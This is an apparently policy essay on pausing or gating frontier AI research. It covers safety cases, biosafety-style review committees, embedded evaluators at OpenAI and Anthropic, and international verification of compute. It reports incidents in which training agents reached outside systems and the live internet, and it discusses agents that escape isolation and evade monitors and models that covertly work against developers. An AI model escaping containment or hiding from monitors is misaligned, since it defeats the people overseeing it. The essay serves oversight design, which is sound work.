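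Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, treat a safety case as an argument about whether a system is safe enough to deploy. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation much earlier, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee, and arguments about AI are not yet as rigorous as those about aircraft or nuclear reactors.

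OpenAI's guidelines cover the training tasks and how the company grades them, tests the model's alignment, and contains and monitors the model. Staff would record their objections beforehand, senior leaders would approve the training run, and the company would need to be able to stop it and return to an earlier version of the model. After an incident, the company would investigate the cause and publish its findings.

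thezvi thinks that following all of this would be a great improvement, but would still not make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of risks, since a list can omit the one that matters. He would also count an incident as soon as a model tries to do something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. That is a good amendment. If a company records only the attempts that succeed, better containment will make a misaligned model look aligned.

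The September incident shows both the use and the weakness of safety cases. OpenAI's existing safety case for its training assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, so the safety case had not kept the run safe. But because OpenAI had written the assumption down, it could see that it no longer had grounds to continue and that other runs might depend on the same assumption.

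Such arguments also tend to rely on safeguards failing independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent escapes from its isolated environment in one run in 100 and that monitors miss one escape in 20. If these failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in one run in 2,000. If every agent skilled enough to escape can also hide from the monitors, the figure is one in 100. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence that one safeguard would still work after another had failed.

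### Which stages the bar must cover

To do its work, a bar on deployment has to cover internal use, and the research that it allows has to meet conditions of its own:

| Stage | What can go wrong if the rule omits it | What the rule could require |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Someone steals a more capable base model, or the company builds one that it cannot make safe | Secure storage and a risk assessment before the run starts |
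| Reinforcement learning and testing | Agents reach outside systems, as they did in July and September 2026 | A safety case, isolation from the live internet, and a tested way to stop every agent |
| Internal use for AI research | The model passes faults to its successor, or research outruns the people checking it | No such use until the model meets the standard for release |
| Other internal use | An agent with wide access damages or leaks company systems | Limited access and constant monitoring |
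| Limited release | Chosen users misuse the model or lose control of it | Approval for named users and purposes |
| Public release | Anyone can misuse the model | Completed safety work |

Some of these requirements are already feasible. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November post, describes a control system that can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. It also reports that OpenAI's employees can give internally deployed models access to the internet, staff messages, code and company infrastructure, and that this access increases the risk. The control system limits damage only if somebody notices the problem in time, and OpenAI's engineers did not in May.

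Amodei's proposed law comes close to this coverage. Diario TI reports that companies would have to assess a frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training it or using it internally, and that regulators could block either step. His 60-to-90-day wait, like the AI Futures Project's rule on older models, would bar the internal use that matters most for building a successor, but only for a fixed time.

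Even a deployment bar with full coverage would not satisfy people who expect alignment to take many years. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that AI research itself should stop as soon as possible, to gain time for an international agreement. If companies may keep training stronger models, they can still create one that their safeguards cannot contain. A bar on deployment suits the period when containment still works and researchers are learning from the contained models. It is a poor substitute for a limit on training once nobody can make a convincing safety case for the next training run.

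Covering internal use could also hinder safety research, because the newest model may be the best tool for it. Anthropic exempts safety and security work from its 14-day wait, but Tech Trenches points out that the company decides which work qualifies. A drafter could narrow the exemption by letting the new model do safety research only where it has no access to the code, data or tests for its successor. Its findings could still influence the successor, but people would have to read and apply them.

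## Deciding who reviews and permits the research

Someone has to judge every safety case and exemption request, and a company that wants to continue its research is a poor judge of its own request. A drafter can give the job to a committee inside the laboratory, outside evaluators who work there, government-licensed private auditors, or a national agency.

| Reviewer | What it can see | Whom it depends on | Whether it can refuse permission |
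|---|---|---|---|
| Committee inside the laboratory | Nearly everything | The company, which employs its members | Only if management accepts its decision |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Whatever their agreement covers | The company, for access and sometimes for money | Not under any agreement announced so far |
| Licensed private auditors | Whatever the law makes the company show them | The companies that hire them and the government that licenses them | Only if the law makes their approval necessary |
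| National agency | Whatever the law makes the company show it | The government and legislature | Only if the law gives it that power |

An internal committee can decide quickly because its members already know the work. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. But senior management, which is under the most pressure to release a model, can approve or reject the recommendations. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

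OpenAI's critics doubt that the oversight above management works either. The non-profit that controls OpenAI kept its authority over safety decisions when the company restructured, but Not For Private Gain (2026) reported early signs that it was not using that authority enough. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These are accusations by opponents, but the framework's wording shows that the internal reviewers cannot stop anything by themselves.

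Embedded evaluators answer to another organisation but work inside an AI company, where they can examine a model long before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to be paid for this kind of work, but its argument follows from the dates of the incident.

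In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration. An outside party, either a licensed auditor or a national agency, would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Licensing private auditors makes more sense when there are too many companies for one agency to inspect.

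### How biologists review research locally

Since 1976, biologists in the United States have worked under the NIH Guidelines that followed Asilomar. An institution that takes NIH money for research with recombinant DNA must have an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews all such research there, including privately funded projects. The committee must have at least five members, including at least two who have no other connection with the institution and who represent the interests of people who live nearby.

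Researchers describe the organism, the DNA they want to insert and the precautions they will take. The committee checks the risk assessment, the laboratory and the staff's training, and sets one of four containment levels. Level 1 is an ordinary teaching laboratory. Level 2 adds restricted access and enclosed cabinets for work that could release droplets. Level 3 adds controlled airflow for work on serious diseases that spread through the air. Level 4 isolates researchers completely from the most dangerous agents.

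The Guidelines also match the amount of review to the danger. The right-hand column suggests how a rule for AI could do the same.

| Who must know or agree | Example in biology | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Most cloning in the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* | Interpretability work on small public models |
| The committee receives notice when work starts | Cell cultures containing no more than two thirds of a virus's genome | Tests of an existing model without internet access |
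| The committee approves beforehand | Altering bacteria that cause disease in people | Agents that write training code while people approve each change |
| The committee and NIH approve beforehand | Cloning genes for toxins that can kill at under 100 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight | Training a model that forecasts place near a capability threshold |
| The committee and the NIH director approve beforehand | Giving a microbe drug resistance it does not acquire naturally, if this could make a disease harder to control | Letting agents design and train a successor without step-by-step human approval |

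NIH can suspend or end an institution's funding for violations. It has also relaxed its review requirements as researchers gained experience with the work. Experiments that needed national approval in the 1970s later needed only a local committee's, and many became exempt.

#### How well the committees have worked

In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked committees across the country for the minutes of their meetings. Some committees had hardly met, some would not release their minutes, and some released minutes that showed little sign of real review. Margaret Race and Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project's American office, drew on this work in a 2008 evaluation in *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*. They questioned whether the committees could oversee the growing number of high-containment laboratories. Hammond opposed much of this research,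 but anybody could check that the minutes were missing.

In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, from laboratory work. The law required the university to report the infection to federal authorities, but it did not. The infection became public only in 2007, after the Sunshine Project requested the university's records. The government then suspended the university's research on the most dangerous pathogens.

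Local committees can also disagree widely about the same project. In 2006, Lee Green and colleagues sent one low-risk study to the ethics committees of 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One committee exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too dangerous. These committees protect patients rather than the public, but biosafety committees likewise apply national rules separately and seldom see one another's decisions.

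Most members of a biosafety committee work for the institution whose grants depend on the committee's approval, and many review their colleagues' projects. The two outside members help only if they can follow the science and are willing to object. Lay people can do both. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA research at Harvard and appointed a board of residents, who heard evidence for months and recommended that the research continue under stricter conditions than NIH's. Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to publish their committees' minutes, which makes inactive committees much easier to spot.

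This evidence mainly shows that a national rule can more easily require a committee than make it do its job. It doesn't show how many accidents the committees prevented or allowed.

### From application to appeal

A graded scheme for AI research could run in six steps:

1. The laboratory applies before the work starts. A named manager describes the project, proposes a level of review, and submits a safety case with a plan for stopping every agent involved.
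2. The committee checks the level. Any one member, including an outsider, can move the project up a level but not down.
3. Reviewers test the safety case's main assumptions and put their objections in writing before the decision.
4. The committee approves the project, approves it with conditions or refuses it. An approval lists the permitted compute, tools and network access, and it expires on a set date.
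5. Monitoring continues during the work. If a model turns out more capable than the application forecast, or an agent tries to get around a restriction, the permission lapses until the committee has looked again.
6. Either side can appeal to the national body. The laboratory can appeal against a refusal, and a dissenting member can appeal against an approval. The work waits in the meantime, and the national body has a deadline.

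In most licensing systems, applicants appeal far more often than anyone else, because only they have lost something. But a wrongful approval of dangerous AI research could do far more harm than a wrongful refusal, so a dissenting reviewer needs to be able to appeal an approval as easily as an applicant can appeal a refusal.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would also let the reviewer inside the laboratory order a short emergency stop, which only an independent body could extend. They would require every override to be recorded and published, with the reason and the name of the person responsible. Because a reviewer who never uses a power can be as useless as one who lacks it, they would also record the reviewer's decisions not to act.

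The scheme is modeled on biosafety review, in which a committee can usually look up a bacterium's risk group. No such list exists for AI models that have not been trained yet, so step 5 matters more for AI than for most biology. A committee could base containment levels on whether a model can reach the live internet, change its own monitoring or use the company's main code.

### Why separate committees let more through

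Suppose ten laboratories each propose the same kind of dangerous project to their own committee. Each committee has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving it, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so the chance that at least one approves is about 40 percent. If one misaligned successor is enough to cause a disaster, everyone's safety depends on the most lenient committee.

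| Number of committees | At least one wrong approval, if each errs 5% of the time | If each errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |

Ten committees would each have to err only about once in 200 decisions to reduce the chance that at least one of them errs on a given decision to 5 percent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. When any member of a group can act alone, the group acts more often than its members' typical judgement would justify.

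A national agency does better than local committees when several projects share a danger and it decides about that danger once, for everyone. If it reviewed ten different projects separately and erred 5 percent of the time, it would have the same 40 percent chance of approving at least one dangerous project as local committees with that error rate. It can also act as a second check on local committees. If it caught four in five of their wrong approvals, the error rate for each project would fall from 5 to 1 percent, and the chance of at least one wrong approval in ten projects would fall from 40 to 10 percent.

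The committees' mistakes would probably not be independent. If they all relied on the same flawed test, they might all be right 95 percent of the time and all wrong 5 percent of the time. A wrong approval would then be less likely than if their mistakes were independent, but it would let ten dangerous projects go ahead at once. A drafter should therefore have committees share their evidence and refusals, so that nobody can shop around for a lenient one, and have the national body use a different test for the riskiest projects.

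### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Outside evaluators were already reviewing some company documents before the September commitments. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February risk report. The reviewers read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the company had removed from the public version of the report, and they received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the updated review. Reviewers without formal power can therefore influence what a company writes, at least when it cooperates.

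Amodei and Altman promised much more in September, when both committed their companies to giving outsiders employee-like access. As late as October 5, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this account did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

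Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had begun receiving this access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can dispute these publicly but cannot reveal what was removed. Other evaluators start with less access, such as SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

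OpenAI signed up four assessors on November 16. The table shows what each will do:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and checking whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and intends to test its monitoring |
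| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Uses interpretability tools to study training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce expects to publish its findings.

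Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that such assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

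The rule on employee conversations is a serious restriction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but a reader may learn only that Apollo heard something important and could not repeat it. Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilot, because nobody forced OpenAI to start one and the assessors are credible.

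Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could use, but a moratorium would need to set a deadline for the repair. Otherwise, a company could delay bad news until it had finished the training run in question.

### What each arrangement can stop

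None of the announced agreements lets evaluators stop research. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had said who outside the company could stop anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may have little effect if companies don't give the findings much weight in their decisions.

Leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, and each company chooses who audits or evaluates it.

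State laws address disclosure more than permission. Amodei lists Illinois's SB 315, from early 2026, among the transparency laws that Anthropic supported. It would contribute to a moratorium through outside audits, which show whether a company follows its own safety rules. California's approach to registering AI auditors would make it easier to identify them and to complain about poor ones. But neither auditing a company nor being registered gives an auditor authority over the next training run.

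The European Union has the strongest powers of the group. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that supply general-purpose models, evaluate the models and require measures against serious risks. It can also restrict a model's sale, have it withdrawn and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But the Act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so it works better for blocking deployment than for imposing a moratorium on research.

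| Arrangement | Inspect | Publish | Stop a release | Stop research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Yes, with narrow redactions | No | No |
| OpenAI's pilot | Yes, within an agreed scope | Yes, with redactions and limits | No | No |
| White House accord | If the company arranges it | If the company agrees | No | No |
| Illinois audits | Yes | In part | No | No |
| California auditor registry | No | Information about auditors | No | No |
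| EU powers over general-purpose models | Yes | In part | Yes | Generally not before a model is marketed |

Government institutes in the United States and Britain also test models by agreement with the companies. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the institutes with concrete improvements to the company's safeguards. They would be a natural base for a national reviewer, but they currently depend on companies' cooperation, as private evaluators do.

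### Turning evaluators into supervisors

In *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026), Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a way to close the gap. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but the paper argues that bank supervisors have three things the evaluators lack: funding that does not come from the bank they inspect, known steps for getting from a question to an order, and the power to act.

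They would put a team with all three inside each frontier laboratory. The laboratories would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would distribute it. The team could take a concern to a named manager, then the company's board, then the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The team could also stop actions on a short, published list, such as training above a compute threshold or letting agents work outside a sandbox.

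The paper would also have each laboratory publish how long it took to build a new model and how long an independent team took to check it. Laboratories could publish these figures immediately and on their own. A longer check would not prove that the model was dangerous. It is more useful to know whether the company has started work on the next model before anyone has resolved the problems found in the last one.

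All this could begin as a contract, without a new law. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks similarly supervised one another through a clearing house that could suspend or expel members. The stop powers would take effect only after a set number of laboratories had signed, so no company would have to accept them alone. But Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a laboratory facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work abroad, and they conclude that lasting oversight needs a statute. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in such schemes. Their own examples also show that regulators can fail to use the powers they have. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

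### Money, scarce experts and politics

Evaluators have a conflict of interest even if nobody tries to influence them, because an evaluator who offends a company may not get access again. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine, which would remove the most obvious conflict but not this one. Goodfire is in a more awkward position. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like a contractor's, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

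Employees also need to feel safe talking to reviewers. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A rule should protect employees who answer a reviewer's questions and let them do so without a manager present.

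Few people can review this research. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the investigators themselves reported these limits. Reviewers who need AI to check AI may also miss problems that the AI misses.

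METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a few people have a large influence over how the world judges both companies. To prevent leaks, the companies discussed barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once, but that would leave even fewer experts available to each. A national agency could employ evaluators permanently and let them compare companies, though it would have to compete with the companies' salaries. Long bans on moving to a laboratory after leaving the agency would reduce regulatory capture but could discourage good people from joining.

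A government agency can fail in two ways. It may become too friendly with the industry, as American aviation regulators did when they let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. Politicians may also use the agency's permits to punish companies they dislike and favour those they depend on. Amodei's proposal would limit the agency to the four dangers he identifies and add protection against favouritism, but it doesn't detail how that protection would work.

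A drafter can make both failures less likely. The statute can list the grounds for refusal, require written reasons and let a court review them quickly. Commissioners can serve fixed terms that do not end when the president's term does. Inspectors from different organisations can examine the same project separately and put any disagreement on the public record. Courts should be able to overturn a refusal that has no evidence behind it, but an agency should not have to prove that a model is dangerous before it can make a laboratory wait. Under the scheme above, the laboratory has to make the case for its project, and the agency can refuse if that case is weak.

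## Checking compliance and dealing with rivals

A national agency can enforce a moratorium only on laboratories in its own country, so a common objection is that a moratorium gives the lead to whoever ignores it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warning that a halt by the United States alone would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute's example was Alibaba, a Chinese company whose chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

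### A company that stops alone

A company that stops alone loses customers to its rivals and does nothing about the risks they create. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pledge to pause. A company that stops still removes its own share of the risk. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk of catastrophe a month, the chance of a catastrophe over 18 months falls from 42 to 30 percent when one stops and the other two carry on as before. In practice, the other two might hire its researchers and speed up. If the company that stopped was also the most careful of the three, the total risk could even rise.

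The AI Futures Project suggests how companies could restrain one another without a government. If they all trusted the same outside assessors, each could lower its risk a little on condition that the others did too, and return to its old pace if they did not. The group admits that any company could end the arrangement by racing again. The objection is therefore strong against a long halt by one company and much weaker against a halt of a few weeks, like those of 2026.

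### A country that stops alone

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. It estimates that China would still need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out what the two estimates imply together. In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research closes *a* units of the capability gap each month, and copying from the leader closes a share *δ* of whatever gap remains. If the leader halts when the gap is *G*, the follower catches up after this many months:

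(1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

Copying slows down as the gap closes, because less is left to copy, so the follower takes longer to catch up than the length of the original lead. For catching up to take 12 months, copying must supply about 80 percent of the follower's progress at the moment of the halt if the lead is six months, 94 percent if it is four months, and 58 percent if it is eight months. If China relied on its own research alone, it would close a six-month gap in about six months, or in 4.4 months if it also had as much compute as the United States. The one-year estimate therefore holds only if China depends heavily on American work.

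Gan also estimates the effects of a halt, starting from the same pessimistic assumptions as the earlier hazard model. The results depend greatly on what happens once the first country has developed AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. That country might be able to end the danger from its rival, for example by a defensive intervention, or the rival might go on to develop such AI too.

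| | Chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger | If both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader stops for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both stop for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

On the first assumption, a joint halt of 12 months lowers the chance to 27 percent, barely better than the leader achieves by stopping alone. The main advantage of an agreement is that it can last longer, since a leader that stops alone loses its lead after 12 months.

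A country acting alone must also be careful about how it slows down. When the follower races, Gan finds that capping the leader's monthly risk raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, and requiring the leader's researchers to use older models raises it to 87 percent. Both rules add most of their delay late, so the follower can catch up while both countries' systems are very dangerous, and Gan assumes that the follower's safety research is slower. Limiting capability research to 5 percent of compute and giving 25 percent to safety lowers the chance to 41 percent, because it spreads out the delay. These results use the first assumption in the table, and they are a reason to prefer compute limits while rivals are racing, even for a drafter who would choose an age limit on models under an agreement.

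The AI Futures Project also answers the objection by arguing that China may want safe development too and follow the American example. It adds that if American companies advance more slowly, Chinese companies have less to copy or steal. American companies are far from able to keep out a foreign state's hackers, so in a race China could steal superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. Slowing down while rapidly improving security might even widen the American lead. If China came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again.

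That last reply works only if American officials notice in time and dare to restart research when systems are most dangerous. Still, the estimates suggest that the racing objection does not rule out a national moratorium of several months but becomes very strong after about a year.

### How long an agreement could hold

Under an agreement, both countries stop their research, so neither falls behind unless the other cheats. The time a cheating follower needs to catch up is also the time the leader has to discover the cheating and resume research. Gan's main result is that this time shrinks the longer the agreement lasts. In the model, both countries keep adding chips and double their compute every six months, so a follower that cheats later has more compute to reach the same frontier. Catching up takes 12 months if the follower cheats at the start of the agreement, 8.6 months if it cheats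 after one year and 5.7 months if it cheats after two.

Whether the agreement survives then depends on how much monitoring the two governments will pay for. Gan assigns each government an invented value for every outcome: 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it complies while the other cheats. A government caught in time ends up in an open race. If the chance of being caught in time is *p*, cheating is worth 1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is less than the 2.5 for mutual compliance once *p* is above about 32 percent.

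Inspectors can deter cheating without being certain to catch it. But they need to monitor more intensively when they have less time, and neither government will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

| Months since the agreement began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
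| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost passes 1.5 at about month 19, after which the governments would stop cooperating. If the agreement also commits both countries to the same amount of safety research, and inspectors verify it, complying becomes safer and therefore more valuable, so cooperation lasts until about month 25.

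Gan chose these inputs for illustration and warns that the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Small changes to the inputs shift the dates considerably. Cooperation lasts until almost month 32 if monitoring costs half as much, and never begins if it costs twice as much. Cooperation ends at about month 11 if the leader needs two months to restart its research, or if compute doubles every three months. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up so fast that no agreement could start at the assumed cost of monitoring.

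The example also assumes that a race has a 40 percent chance of causing catastrophe, while in Gan's own scenario the chance is 80 percent. At 80 percent, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Safety research during the halt gradually makes a race less deadly, which makes the threat more believable. Under the scenario's higher risks, cooperation is possible only from about month 6 to month 10.

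Deterrence may not be enough for people who fear even a single misaligned successor. If the chance of detection is 32 percent, a government that cheats anyway, perhaps because it has misjudged the odds, succeeds about two times in three. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring. At Gan's prices, this would cost each country about 5.2 at the start, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Inspections that are adequate in the first year may also be inadequate in the third. Gan suggests a standard of detection that tightens over time or an earlier scheduled restart.

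### Whether racing pays at all

Gan's model assumes that a government would cheat if it could get away with it. Roussel and colleagues argue that this need not be true, because a superintelligence that nobody controls threatens the country that built it as much as it threatens that country's rival. In their May 2026 preprint, they model two states that each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers.

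A simplified version with invented odds shows the reasoning. Let a safe win be worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning later, so the pause is worth 0.5 to each. A state that races alone faces a 15% chance of catastrophe and otherwise wins, so racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. This is better than a joint pause only if *C* is below 2.33. A government that thinks a catastrophe would be three times as bad as winning would be good therefore has no reason to break a joint pause, even in secret. It still has a reason to race if it expects its rival to race, because the danger then exists anyway.

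The full model also includes how far apart the states are, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how sure they are that superintelligence is possible. It produces four situations:

| Situation | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Both consider a catastrophe extremely costly |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to; otherwise both race | Both prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will take advantage |
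| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader expects to win anyway, and the follower sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears losing more than catastrophe, especially when they are nearly level |

Roussel and colleagues accept that there is little room for a moratorium now, but they think that room is growing because people increasingly regard superintelligence as dangerous. They cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But a poll of Americans is weak evidence of what the US government would do, and no evidence of what the Chinese government would do. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

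Its argument does refute the claim that racing is always in a country's interest. Whether governments race depends on what they believe about the danger, which neither paper measures. Verification helps in either case, because it can deter a government that is tempted to cheat and can show a government that prefers a joint pause that its rival has paused too.

### What arms control can teach

Rivals have reached difficult agreements before. Gan cites the Soviet-American limits on strategic nuclear weapons, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Paris Agreement on greenhouse gases. The nuclear agreements are the closest precedent because the parties were enemies and each feared the other would secretly gain an advantage. In 1989, an American assessment of how to verify the START treaty on strategic weapons distinguished three tasks: collecting information,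 judging whether a violation mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. If AI inspectors found a room of undeclared chips, the same tasks would follow in the same order, possibly with only a few months to complete them.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention shows how a ban without inspections can fail. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for about two decades after signing it.

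The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can make a country less secure. An inspector who learns enough about a data centre to confirm what it does may also learn how to steal its models or attack it. The only drawback of monitoring in Gan's model is the resources it uses, so the model probably understates what governments would give up.

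Chips are also harder to monitor than missiles. Inspectors can count missiles and be fairly sure what they are for, but a chip that runs a permitted model for customers can be used to train a forbidden one later the same day. An AI agreement therefore has to verify how countries use their chips as well as how many they own.

### What inspectors could check

| Step | How inspectors would do it | How ready the method is | How a country could cheat |
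|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips | Compare official lists with manufacturers' sales records | Feasible now | Keep some chips off the list |
| Inspecting data centres | Visit declared sites and count the chips | Feasible now, if both governments agree | Use a site that nobody declared |
| Confirming what chips do | Read job logs, with auditors on site | Evaluators already work inside companies, mainly to study safety | Mislabel jobs or falsify logs |
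| Confirming it by technical means | Network taps, signed reports from chips, mathematical proofs | Not yet ready to verify a treaty | Tamper with the equipment |
| Interviewing staff | Speak to them privately and protect those who report violations | Feasible now in some countries | Intimidate staff or employ very few |

A declaration of chips is useful only if it is nearly complete. The AI Futures Project calls chips outside an agreement "dark compute" and wants governments to start limiting it now. Even a small amount could matter. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research yields only as much as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would, but the follower still catches up in a year because it can copy the rest. If that is roughly right, an inventory that missed 2 or 3 percent of the chips could miss the whole violation.

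Inspectors can visit known data centres to confirm how many chips they hold. Large sites are hard to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling, but a country could hide chips by spreading them across many ordinary buildings.

#### Confirming what the chips do

Confirming how a country uses its chips is harder than counting them. For a moratorium in one country, the AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside the companies should be enough if the government enforces the rules. Two technical tools could make cheating harder still. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that can issue a signed statement identifying the program it is running. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it did a computation as claimed without revealing its data or methods. Chipmakers already sell processors with sealed areas, and researchers have produced such proofs for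 small computations. But the AI Futures Project says both tools still need funding before anyone can rely on them for verification.

These methods are hard to defeat without physically altering the equipment. A company is unlikely to do that in its own data centre, but a government could, or it could tamper with the chips before they arrived. An international agreement would therefore also need checks built into hardware. A network tap, for example, records the traffic between chips, which can help distinguish a training run from ordinary use by customers. The AI Futures Project also wants a way to refit data centres so they can run finished models but not train new ones. It says developers would have to produce such hardware fairly quickly for a treaty to use it.

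Detailed monitoring could expose customers' conversations to a foreign government. The AI Futures Project suggests having AI systems do some of the auditing, since people can wipe an AI auditor's memory after it reports its result. However, both governments would first have to trust the auditor, and it could share faults with the models it checks.

#### Staff and whistleblowers

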